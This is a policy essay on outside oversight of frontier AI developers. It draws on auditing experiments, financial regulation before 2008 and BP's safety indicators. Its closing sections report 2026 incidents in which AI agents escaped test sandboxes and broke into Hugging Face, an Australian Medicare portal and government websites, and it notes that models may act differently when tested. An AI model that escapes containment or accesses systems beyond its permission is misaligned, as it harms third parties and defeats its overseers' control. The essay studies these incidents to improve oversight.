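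A group might also be too hostile. Conflict can attract donations, and some activists may enjoy it. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups often behave this way because regulators exclude them. In their model, a group that can't tell whether a firm is cheating does best by always demanding punishment. They argue that a group with real influence has more to gain from cooperation, and give the Swedish and Australian trade union federations as examples.

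They call their case for tripartism purely theoretical, and one study they discuss suggests the opposite. John Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective in American states where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and workers may complain more because enforcement is poor. Filing a complaint is also a much weaker form of involvement than taking part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm.

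### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on outside checking comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

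The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- A separate team repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

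Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They apparently expected the regulator to act on an honest report.

Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A government that assigned auditors to AI developers but never checked their work might get a much smaller benefit. Gujarat's auditors could compare instrument readings with a numerical limit, while an AI auditor often has only the developer's own threshold. Still, a second team could rerun a random sample of an AI auditor's tests, just as the researchers repeated the pollution measurements.

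### Who can look inside a frontier developer

| Outside party | What it can see | Who pays | Who publishes the findings | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and similar evaluators | What the developer agrees to show | Varies; METR doesn't charge developers for evaluations | The evaluator, subject to its agreement with the developer | None |
| Government institutes | What the developer agrees to show | Taxpayers | The institute, subject to similar agreements | None over a release |
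| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer | The developer, with redactions | A right to access, but not to sue |
| California's verification organisations | What the client agrees to show | Usually the client | The law doesn't require anyone to | None |
| Whistleblowers | What they see at work | The developer, as their employer | Officials, if they choose to | Protection from retaliation |

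METR depends on developers for access, though not for fees. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, and said its other reports hadn't required such approval. An honest evaluator in that position can still leave out something the public needs to know.

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models that developers choose to share. They can handle secrets that a private evaluator can't, but they answer to governments that may want their own AI companies to succeed. Tripartism is supposed to guard against such sympathy for the companies, so a government institute can't replace an independent group.

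Illinois gives auditors the strongest right of access. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a large developer must show its annual auditor unredacted versions of the documents the law requires. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer can require the auditor to read the documents on its premises and can forbid note-taking.

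The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive a redacted copy, which makes it harder for them to tell whether the developer removed trade secrets or embarrassing information.

As with the audits in Google's proposal, a company can pass the Illinois audit by faithfully following a weak framework. An auditor that finds a violation can't take the company to court, because only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

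California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations may accept payment from the companies they assess, at market rates and on terms that don't depend on the result. Each must report to the state every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

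The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, anyone selling an audit of compliance with state AI law must register. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. Earlier versions would also have stopped an auditor from joining the client for 12 months afterwards. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

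Developers may have little reason to use this system voluntarily. Under the original SB 813, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators removed this presumption. An audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit about harm. This helps victims but makes certification less valuable to a company. Governor Newsom's November recommendations would make independent testing compulsory, and Random Length News reports that in a September executive order he told state agencies to fast-track both laws.

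Whistleblowers can see things that a developer would hide from an auditor, such as an instruction to rerun a test until the model passes. Illinois's whistleblower provisions take effect in January 2027, a year before its audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The law defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not qualify. Even a protected employee risks their career by speaking up, so whistleblowing works better as a supplement to audits than as a replacement.

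### The promise to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, who could learn more than an ordinary auditor. An evaluator who stays for months could see how staff choose tests and argue about the results, which someone on a short visit would probably miss.

No law supports either promise, so each company can choose its evaluators, limit what they publish and ask them to leave. Little is publicly known about whom the companies have admitted since then, or on what terms. Under the White House Accord, both companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December. Hiring one wouldn't fulfil the September promise, because an auditor can assess a company's controls without being there every day.

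The terms on which evaluators work will matter more than the number of evaluators. If a company can end the arrangement after a bad report, its evaluators have much the same incentive to report favorably as Gujarat's old auditors had. A fixed term, funding from a source other than the company and a right to publish without its approval would make them much more independent.

### The case for competing private regulators

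In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a larger role for private bodies. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, but that leaving the rules to industry lets private companies make decisions that belong to voters. Under their proposal, the government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Competition would give the regulators a reason to invent better and cheaper ways of checking, such as software that continually samples a bank's AI decisions.

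The argument depends on whether the government can tell good private regulators from bad ones. This is fairly easy when the goal is to reduce fraudulent bank transactions, which officials can count, but much harder when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The argument doesn't depend on trusting Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system could regulate.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which developers could earn certification from a licensed body. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball thinks the alternative is worse because judges and juries without expertise would set the first AI safety standards through individual lawsuits.

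The obvious objection is that developers would choose the most lenient verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that a verifier that depends on developers for income has a financial reason to lower its standards. The essay says SB 813 failed, but Newsom signed the weakened version on 9 September. The objection also applies to two other schemes the essay describes. The federal FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, and Connecticut has created a pilot where certification from up to five such bodies would help a company in court.

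Supporters of private auditing often compare it with accounting. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's fraudulent accounts, which gives other auditors a strong reason to be careful. But Andersen had the same reason and approved the accounts anyway. The threat of ruin may therefore be too remote to outweigh fees from a large client.

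Ball's own remedy is that if the government revokes a lax verifier's licence, all of the verifier's clients lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would therefore avoid a verifier that also certified reckless ones. This would give developers a stake in each other's conduct, like the one that made nuclear operators inspect each other. However, officials might hesitate to remove protection from several of the country's largest companies at once. They could act early if an investigation showed that a verifier was ignoring violations, but in Ball's example they act only after a major harm.

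AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. That gives the insurer a better incentive than a fee gives a verifier, at least for moderate harms. But the insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit. If a policy covers $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion.

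The Gujarat experiment suggests a more direct solution. The state could license several verifiers, assign them to developers, pay them from a levy on the industry and have someone else repeat a sample of their tests. Verifiers could still compete for work, because the state could assign more of it to those whose results the repeat tests confirmed. This arrangement would remove much of the incentive to be lenient while keeping the expertise that Hadfield and Ball want from the private sector. California's idea of assigning auditors to developers would be a step towards it. If there were only two or three qualified verifiers, though, the same people would soon be auditing the same companies again.

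### Who meets the tripartite test

None of today's outside parties has all three powers that tripartism requires. Illinois's auditors come closest to having the required access to information, but they have no seat in negotiations between officials and developers and no power to sue. METR and the embedded evaluators have only the access that companies grant them. Whistleblowers may know more than any of them, but protection from retaliation doesn't let an employee enforce a safety framework.

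An auditor checks the developer, while a tripartite group also watches the regulator and can act if the regulator won't. Honest auditing alone would not help if an Attorney General read a damning report and did nothing.

In California there is hardly any negotiation for a third party to join. The absence of a third party matters more in New York and the European Union, where AI offices are responsible for dealing with developers about their frameworks. Ayres and Braithwaite expect capture in cooperative relationships of this kind.

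Lawmakers could fill that gap without letting every campaign group sue. They could give one group a seat for a fixed term, let other groups compete for it, pay for technical experts and allow the group to go to court only if the regulator failed to act on a suspected breach. The group could be a charity or an association of businesses. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental companies might be well placed to monitor car quality, because they know the product and suffer when it fails. An association of hospitals or software companies could play the same role for cyberattacks by AI.

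## Whether regulators can judge a firm's own risk models: finance before 2008

A public-interest group with a seat in every negotiation would still have to work out whether a developer's own tests measure the danger. Financial regulators had a similar problem before 2008, because banks used their own mathematical models to calculate how much they might lose. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) and America's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relied on these models, and both supervised banks that collapsed.

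### How the FSA used principles

The FSA, which regulated British finance until 2013, practised principles-based regulation. It set broad standards and left firms to work out what the standards meant in detail. For example, one of its eleven Principles for Businesses required firms to treat customers fairly.

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) compares that principle with a precise rule that a firm must carry out small orders within one business day. An inspector can easily check whether a firm has followed the precise rule, but a firm can avoid it by combining small orders into a large one, and some customers would do better if the firm took longer. The principle is harder to evade, but the firm and the regulator may disagree about what is fair.

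Principles also let a regulator punish conduct that nobody had foreseen. Five Citigroup traders in London built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, and the bank then bought some back at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets but broke no specific rule. In 2005 the FSA relied on two principles, about care and risk management, to fine Citigroup £4 million and take its £9.96 million profit.

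Black distinguishes between having principles in the rulebook and regulating by them, which takes constant discussion between regulator and firm about what the principles require. The FSA did both to some extent, though its handbook still ran to several thousand pages. California's SB 53 sets broad duties but does not provide for this kind of discussion.

### Black's seven paradoxes

Black argues that principles can produce the opposite of what their supporters want. She identifies seven such paradoxes, four of which are in the table.

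| Paradox | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | A general principle acquires a precise meaning that nobody has written into the rules | London's junior stock market expected companies to offer at least 10 percent of their shares to the public, though its rules gave no figure |
| Communication | Plain language leaves firms less sure what the regulator wants | Compliance staff and lawyers pored over FSA speeches for hints about the fair treatment of customers |
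| Internal management | Extra discretion overloads a weak compliance department | In a PwC survey, 30 percent of financial institutions said that their boards' incomplete grasp or acceptance of compliance was a significant hurdle |
| Ethics | Staff stop asking what is right and start asking what the firm can get away with | Consultants advised firms to weigh the cost of complying against the risk of a penalty |

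The other three paradoxes concern compliance, enforcement and trust, and they matter most for frontier AI.

Principles give firms freedom in how they comply, but a firm that doesn't know what the regulator will accept may copy other firms. When the FSA told firms to show that they treated customers fairly, a relatively small group of consultants sold them broadly similar systems. Black had only anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" to buy the most expensive ones, and nobody had yet studied the effects in detail. AI developers could converge in the same way if they hire the same lawyers and evaluators, and there would then be little of the experimentation that justified making the law flexible.

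A regulator has to enforce principles or firms won't take them seriously, but if it punishes every mistake, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. It also needs political support to enforce them. When an earlier British regulator ordered firms to review pensions they had wrongly sold, the firms complained that it was changing the rules retroactively, since it had done nothing about such sales for years. The regulator had enough political support to insist. An AI regulator that had accepted a developer's weak threshold for two years would face the same complaint, and would perhaps have less support.

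The trust paradox is that principles can build trust between a regulator and a firm but don't work without it. For example, the FSA promised that a firm could use industry guidance as a "shield" against enforcement if the FSA had confirmed the guidance and the firm followed it. The FSA also promised not to punish a firm merely for departing from the guidance. A firm that doubted this would follow the guidance as if it were a detailed rule. The regulator also has to trust firms to do more than the minimum. This is risky when a firm profits from the activity the regulator wants it to limit, and a trusting regulator may not look closely enough to notice if the firm does only the minimum.

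### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that grew quickly by borrowing from other financial institutions and selling packages of its loans to investors. By the end of 2006, ordinary savers provided less than a quarter of its funding. When investors stopped buying mortgage debt in the summer of 2007, the bank couldn't replace this funding. The Bank of England agreed to lend it emergency funds in September, and customers queued outside branches to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

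The FSA had considered Northern Rock one of its safer banks. About eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel gave it the lightest form of supervision and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The panel did not have to see any serious financial analysis before deciding.

The FSA's internal auditors then examined its supervision of Northern Rock. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that supervisors held eight meetings with the bank between January 2005 and August 2007. Northern Rock was the only "high-impact" firm, meaning one whose failure would do serious damage, for which the FSA had no programme for fixing risks. The auditors criticised supervisors for not pressing the bank about its business model as markets changed, and managers for not checking the supervisors' work. They also found that the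 FSA had assigned too few staff to the bank and made poor use of the information it already had.

The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, accepted that its supervision of Northern Rock was below standard. In Langton (2008), *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, he says it is "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome. His view is fair, because supervisors might have understood the danger and still failed to persuade a profitable bank to grow more slowly.

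In June 2007, the FSA also approved Northern Rock's use of its own models to calculate how much capital it needed against bad loans. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and the basic requirement was 8 percent of a bank's assets after weighting them for risk. Under the old rules, a typical mortgage counted at half its value, so a £100,000 loan needed £4,000 of capital. The bank's chief executive told MPs that the new weight was 15 percent, which cut the requirement to £1,200, though transitional limits would have delayed much of the reduction. In July 2007, Northern Rock announced a 30 percent increase in its interim dividend.

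However, *The Turner Review* (2009), the FSA's own study of the crisis, attributes the bank's failure to a loss of funding rather than to any immediately evident problem with the quality of its loans. Even models that measured bad loans perfectly would not have revealed the more urgent danger to the FSA. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by carefully checking a developer's biological weapons tests but missing the AI model's most serious risk because the framework didn't cover it.

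### Why supervisors didn't challenge the models

In March 2008 the FSA's board reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation. The FSA said its handling of Northern Rock was at the "extreme end of the spectrum" of its supervision and was not its general practice (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*).

A year later, the FSA's review described a wider problem. The agency had assumed that markets usually correct themselves and that a bank's managers can judge its business better than a regulator. Supervisors therefore checked whether a bank had the right committees, systems and reports, but seldom challenged its strategy. When a bank proposed someone to run its risk management, the FSA checked for past misconduct but left the bank to judge the person's technical skill.

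Regulators had also written value at risk, the industry's favourite measure of risk, into the rules on how much capital banks needed for trading. To calculate it, a bank looks at how the prices of its investments moved over a recent period, often a year, and estimates the loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. It then holds a multiple of that amount as capital.

A calm year makes the estimate fall, so banks can take larger positions just before a crisis. The method gives little information about how bad the hundredth day might be, particularly if the bank assumes that extreme losses are as rare as under a normal distribution. It also assumes that a bank's own trades don't affect prices. If many banks use similar models and all try to sell at once, prices fall and the models' estimates lead them to sell more. The FSA's review concludes that the danger to the whole system may be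 greatest when measured risk is lowest.

### The SEC and the investment banks

The SEC created its programme because a European directive required large financial groups operating in the EU to have a supervisor for the whole group, and the big American investment banks had none. In 2004 the SEC offered to supervise any that volunteered. In return, their brokerage subsidiaries could use the banks' own models to calculate capital, instead of fixed deductions for each type of asset.

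Five groups relied on the SEC in this way: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The New York Times reported in October 2008 that the SEC had assigned seven people to examine the parent companies, which had combined assets of more than $4 trillion. Their office had been without a director since March 2007.

Bear Stearns nearly ran out of cash in March 2008, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve. In a report on the programme that September, the SEC's inspector general questioned whether its capital and liquidity requirements were adequate, because Bear Stearns had met them. SEC staff had known that the bank held a high concentration of mortgage securities, had borrowed heavily and had weaknesses in its risk management, but they had not made it reduce these risks.

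The inspector general also found that the SEC had let four of the five groups start using their models before it finished inspecting them. Staff had allowed the banks' internal auditors to do work that the rules assigned to external auditors. The SEC division that ran the programme disputed several of the findings.

By the time the report came out, Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy and Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies, which put them under the Federal Reserve. SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the programme on 26 September, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". He pointed out that a bank could leave at any time, which had weakened the SEC's authority from the start.

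There is only weak evidence for the common criticism that the 2004 rule let the banks borrow far more than before. Congress's audit office looked at four of the groups it had studied earlier and found that three had more debt relative to equity at the end of 1998 than at the end of 2006. The stronger criticism is that the programme made the banks look supervised when hardly anyone was willing or able to overrule them.

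### Whether the principles or the supervisors failed

One diagnosis is that principles-based regulation was itself the mistake. If a regulator believes firms understand their risks best, it will hire fewer experts and ask fewer awkward questions. The FSA's account of its old philosophy supports this view. So does the trust paradox, because an approach that depends on trust can make scepticism seem rude.

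In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010), the Canadian legal scholar Cristie Ford argues instead that principles-based regulation can work, but only if regulators have enough people, information and expertise, can cope with complicated markets, and hear from people who don't share the industry's outlook. By that standard, neither the FSA nor the SEC properly tested the approach.

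Most of the detailed evidence favours Ford. The FSA's rules didn't prevent it from meeting Northern Rock more often or demanding an analysis of the bank's funding. Black also gives the example of Australia's financial regulator, which became much tougher after a large insurer collapsed, without any change in legislation. *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010) adds that precise rules "did not fare much better" in the crisis. Value at risk was part of a detailed capital rule, so a regulator could enforce that rule exactly and still miss the danger.

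Yet Ford's conditions are so demanding that they are also an argument against relying on principles. A regulator needs its best people when an industry is profitable, popular and confident that it has the risks under control, which is also when politicians are least likely to pay for them. Expertise may also not be enough. SEC staff noticed several of the warning signs, and more experts might have found others without getting anyone to act on them.

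Better supervision of individual banks might not have been enough either. According to the FSA's review, the failure to look at the financial system as a whole was much more important than any failure in supervising a particular firm. The Bank of England studied the wider risks but didn't turn its findings into policy, while the FSA concentrated on individual institutions.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

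| | Banks before 2008 | Frontier developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own measurement | Capital models, which regulators sometimes had to approve | Capability evaluations, which American states don't approve and the EU's AI Office can question |
| Regulator's staff | Seven SEC examiners for five groups | A federal testing unit with a budget for about ten good engineers |
| Correlated errors | Similar models and assumptions, and simultaneous selling | Similar tests and some of the same evaluators |
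| Competitive pressure | Growth, bonuses and rivalry between financial centres | Faster releases and rivalry between companies and countries |

A lower risk weight let Northern Rock pay larger dividends, much as a low score on a dangerous-capability test lets a developer avoid expensive safeguards. Neither firm has to cheat to get the result it wants, because it can stop looking for errors once it has a convenient answer.

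Staff numbers alone are a poor guide to whether a regulator can challenge a firm. New York's AI office will have only a few developers to understand, as the SEC had only five banking groups. But the SEC's example suggests that having few firms to supervise helps little if officials don't feel able to say no to them.

Common tests would let the AI Office compare developers, but they also raise a serious concern about correlated errors. If all the developers used the same hacking test and it missed an important method of attack, each could pass a dangerous model. Regulators could reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and paying separate teams to attack the same model in different ways.

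Competition affects regulators as well as firms. Black describes principles-based regulation as a weapon in the battle for business between London and New York. Politicians and consultants urged American regulators to become more like the FSA. Officials who worry about losing the AI industry to another state or country have a similar reason to be lenient.

An AI developer's risk estimates are harder to check than a bank's. A bank can at least check its model's predictions about ordinary days. If it trades on 250 days a year, losses should exceed the model's one-in-a-hundred estimate on two or three of them, so ten such days would be strong evidence that the model is wrong. A developer can't test its estimates of catastrophic risk by counting catastrophes in this way. Unlike a mortgage portfolio, an AI model might also behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

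Banks can hold extra capital in case their models are wrong, and a central bank can lend to them in an emergency. An AI developer can leave a safety margin below its threshold, but money can't retrieve stolen model weights. However, banks are more exposed to each other's failures. They lend to each other and sell into the same markets, so one bank's failure can quickly bring down others, whereas one AI developer's failure needn't make its rivals' models more dangerous.

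The FSA's review recommended limiting a bank's total borrowing relative to its capital, regardless of the results from its risk models. Such a limit is crude because it treats safe and risky assets alike, but errors in the bank's models don't weaken it. A comparable AI rule could require strong protection for the weights of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, even if the developer found no dangerous abilities in testing. The rule would burden developers of some harmless models, but it would also protect the public in some cases where testing missed a dangerous ability.

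### Starting with principles and adding rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose that governments start with broad principles for frontier AI, have regulators and outsiders closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. The regime would probably rely more on specific rules over time, though they accept that some requirements could be specific from the start.

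Schuett and colleagues base their case on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are changing quickly and poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public's. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertain law. If some of these assumptions are wrong, they say, a regime with more rules might be better.

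The history of finance casts most doubt on the assumption that a regulator can judge a company's practices. Assessing a company's model is easier than designing a rule for every model, but the FSA and the SEC assessed models badly even with legal powers and decades of financial data. An AI regulator that can't yet write good tests may also struggle to recognise flaws in a company's tests.

The FSA adopted its philosophy first and began a major programme to strengthen its supervision only after Northern Rock had failed. The programme brought more staff for the largest banks, better technical skills and more attention to business models. The Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis*, a report by British MPs, welcomed the programme as necessary but not sufficient, and said that the FSA had "failed dreadfully" in supervising banks. The American state laws could repeat this sequence, because they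 let developers choose their own thresholds before the states have shown that they can challenge those choices.

Schuett and colleagues anticipate the problem and call for close oversight and urgent hiring, so a government that adopted only the principles would not be following their advice. A legislature could tie the principles more firmly to oversight by letting developers rely on their own evaluations only where the regulator has the staff to repeat them. Where it does not, simple precautions would apply whatever the evaluations showed.

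Waiting for practice to mature also risks adopting a method that is common but flawed. Value at risk was standard across the industry by the time regulators adopted it, and much of the industry was wrong about what it could measure. Before turning a common AI evaluation into law, a regulator should therefore ask for evidence that it finds dangers other tests miss. For example, the regulator could hide a known dangerous ability in a model, give the model to evaluators, and see whether the test detects it.

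## Whether self-regulation can be trusted when catastrophes are too rare to measure

A regulator can check whether a test works by hiding a dangerous ability in a model and seeing whether the test finds it. It can't check in a similar way whether a developer's whole safety programme prevents catastrophes, because frontier AI hasn't yet caused one. Supporters and critics of self-regulation agree on this but draw opposite conclusions.

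### Two conclusions from the same fact

Supporters argue that a rule about results is useless if nobody can measure them. Coglianese and Crum write that AI's harmful outputs may be too numerous or too hard to define, or may be practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. They make an exception for narrow tools, since a regulator can test an AI braking system like any other brakes. But where harms are hidden or hard to specify, they think making firms manage their own risks may be "the only practical option".

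Critics doubt that anyone would notice if a firm stopped trying. Responsible Care's failure to cut pollution became known only through emissions reports that the law required. If results can't be seen, a careless developer can keep its customers and reputation, and its rivals won't know to put pressure on it.

Both sides could be right. Governments might have no better option than firm-run risk management and still be unable to tell whether it works.

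### What a clean record can show

Suppose that each trial has the same chance, p, of a catastrophe, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Six developers signed the White House Accord, and safety frameworks have existed for roughly three years. If each developer's year counts as one trial, n is 18 and the bound is about 3/18, or 17 percent. The exact figure is 15 percent, because the shortcut slightly overestimates the bound when n is small. If each developer had a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the following year, the chance that at least one of the six would do so would be 63 percent.

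The true rate may be far lower, and other evidence may give good reason to think so, but the clean record can't establish it. The six developers would need about 500 years without a catastrophe to lower the bound to one in a thousand.

Counting each request to a model as a trial doesn't help. If a model answers a billion requests in a year without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is three per billion requests. At that rate, another billion requests the next year would produce three catastrophes on average.

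A clean record is also a poor way to tell careful developers from careless ones. If a careful developer has a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 1 percent chance, their chances of a clean record after ten years are 99 percent and 90 percent, respectively. An insurer that started out thinking a developer was equally likely to be either kind would be only 52 percent sure, after ten clean years, that it was careful.

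The real data are weaker still, because the trials are neither identical nor independent. Developers keep replacing their models, and a safe year with an old model is little evidence that a new one that is much better at hacking will be safe. Developers also use similar tests, so they could all fail at once.

| Which trials count | n | Exact upper bound on the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer in each of three years | 18 | 15% |
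| Only the latest year, because earlier models were too different | 6 | 39% |
| One trial a year, because all six developers would fail together | 3 | 63% |

### How BP measured the wrong thing

Other hazardous industries deal with this problem by measuring precursors, the smaller failures that tend to come before a disaster. These are common enough to count, but a company has to choose the right ones.

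On 23 March 2005, an accident at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel, known as the Baker Panel, to review safety at its U.S. refineries. The panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP had judged both mainly by injury rates. Those rates were improving, which gave the company a "false sense of confidence" about explosions.

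BP did have some more relevant figures, but it apparently didn't understand or accept what they implied. It also combined the figures from different refineries as it passed them up to senior managers, so poor results at one refinery could go unnoticed. The panel thought staff probably underreported incidents and near misses. BP's auditors mostly checked whether legally required safety systems were in place, and seldom whether they worked.

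The panel recommended that BP use both lagging indicators, which count failures after they happen, and leading indicators, which show whether safeguards are working before a failure happens. One leading indicator is the share of equipment inspections that staff finish on time. The panel also wanted the whole industry to agree on a common set of indicators. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the accident, also called for new indicators and better incident reporting at BP.

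The panel's report shows that a large company can collect safety data for years and misread its main danger. It can't show that better indicators would have prevented the accident, because the panel didn't investigate the cause. An AI developer could also misread its main danger by tracking how often its chatbot refuses harmful requests. That rate could improve every month while the company got worse at containing its most capable models.

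### The agents that escaped in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 look like precursors of a more serious loss of control. In the best known, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when its agents got out of their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for the test's solutions.

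Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

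OpenAI found a third case itself, but slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

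The Australian government was slow too. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed more cases. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) identifies the three federal agencies involved. OpenAI's chief executive said the company's review of how its agents had used the internet was "extensive and ongoing" (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026).

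California's complaint says OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of these cases by the time the state sued, IBTimes UK reports. The larger number doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the state's allegations.

OpenAI rejects the accusation that it has been secretive. Its spokesman said in a statement carried by The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) that the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. He also said that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit singled OpenAI out.

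### Whether these incidents work as precursor data

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and the incidents have some of the qualities of a good indicator. An agent that escapes its sandbox has already defeated one of the safeguards against a much worse outcome. Escapes also seem frequent enough to compare between developers. If one developer had 40 in a year and another had 20 with the same amount of testing, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2 percent of the time, assuming the escapes were independent.

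They can also show whether a particular safeguard has improved. In July, OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before staff intervened. Detection seems to have improved much more than the company's speed in stopping a run.

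The number of escapes a developer reports depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose one developer has 100 escapes and detects 80 percent of them, while another has 200 and detects 20 percent. The first reports 80 and the second reports 40, so the more dangerous developer appears twice as safe. OpenAI's total is high partly because it searched billions of old runs.

Disclosure has also depended heavily on OpenAI's decisions. The public had heard about roughly a third of the cases the company admitted to California, and it learned of the wiki posts and the attack on Hugging Face because outsiders reported them first. OpenAI has since adopted a disclosure framework. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* quotes the company's promise to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The Australian documents mention a deadline of six business days for incidents that are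 "ready for disclosure" and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. These commitments are useful, but OpenAI apparently decides when an incident is ready, and it can change the framework.

The incidents therefore support the critics more than the supporters for now. They show that AI has precursors to catastrophe that people could count, but nobody outside the companies can yet use the counts to rank developers or tell whether one is improving.

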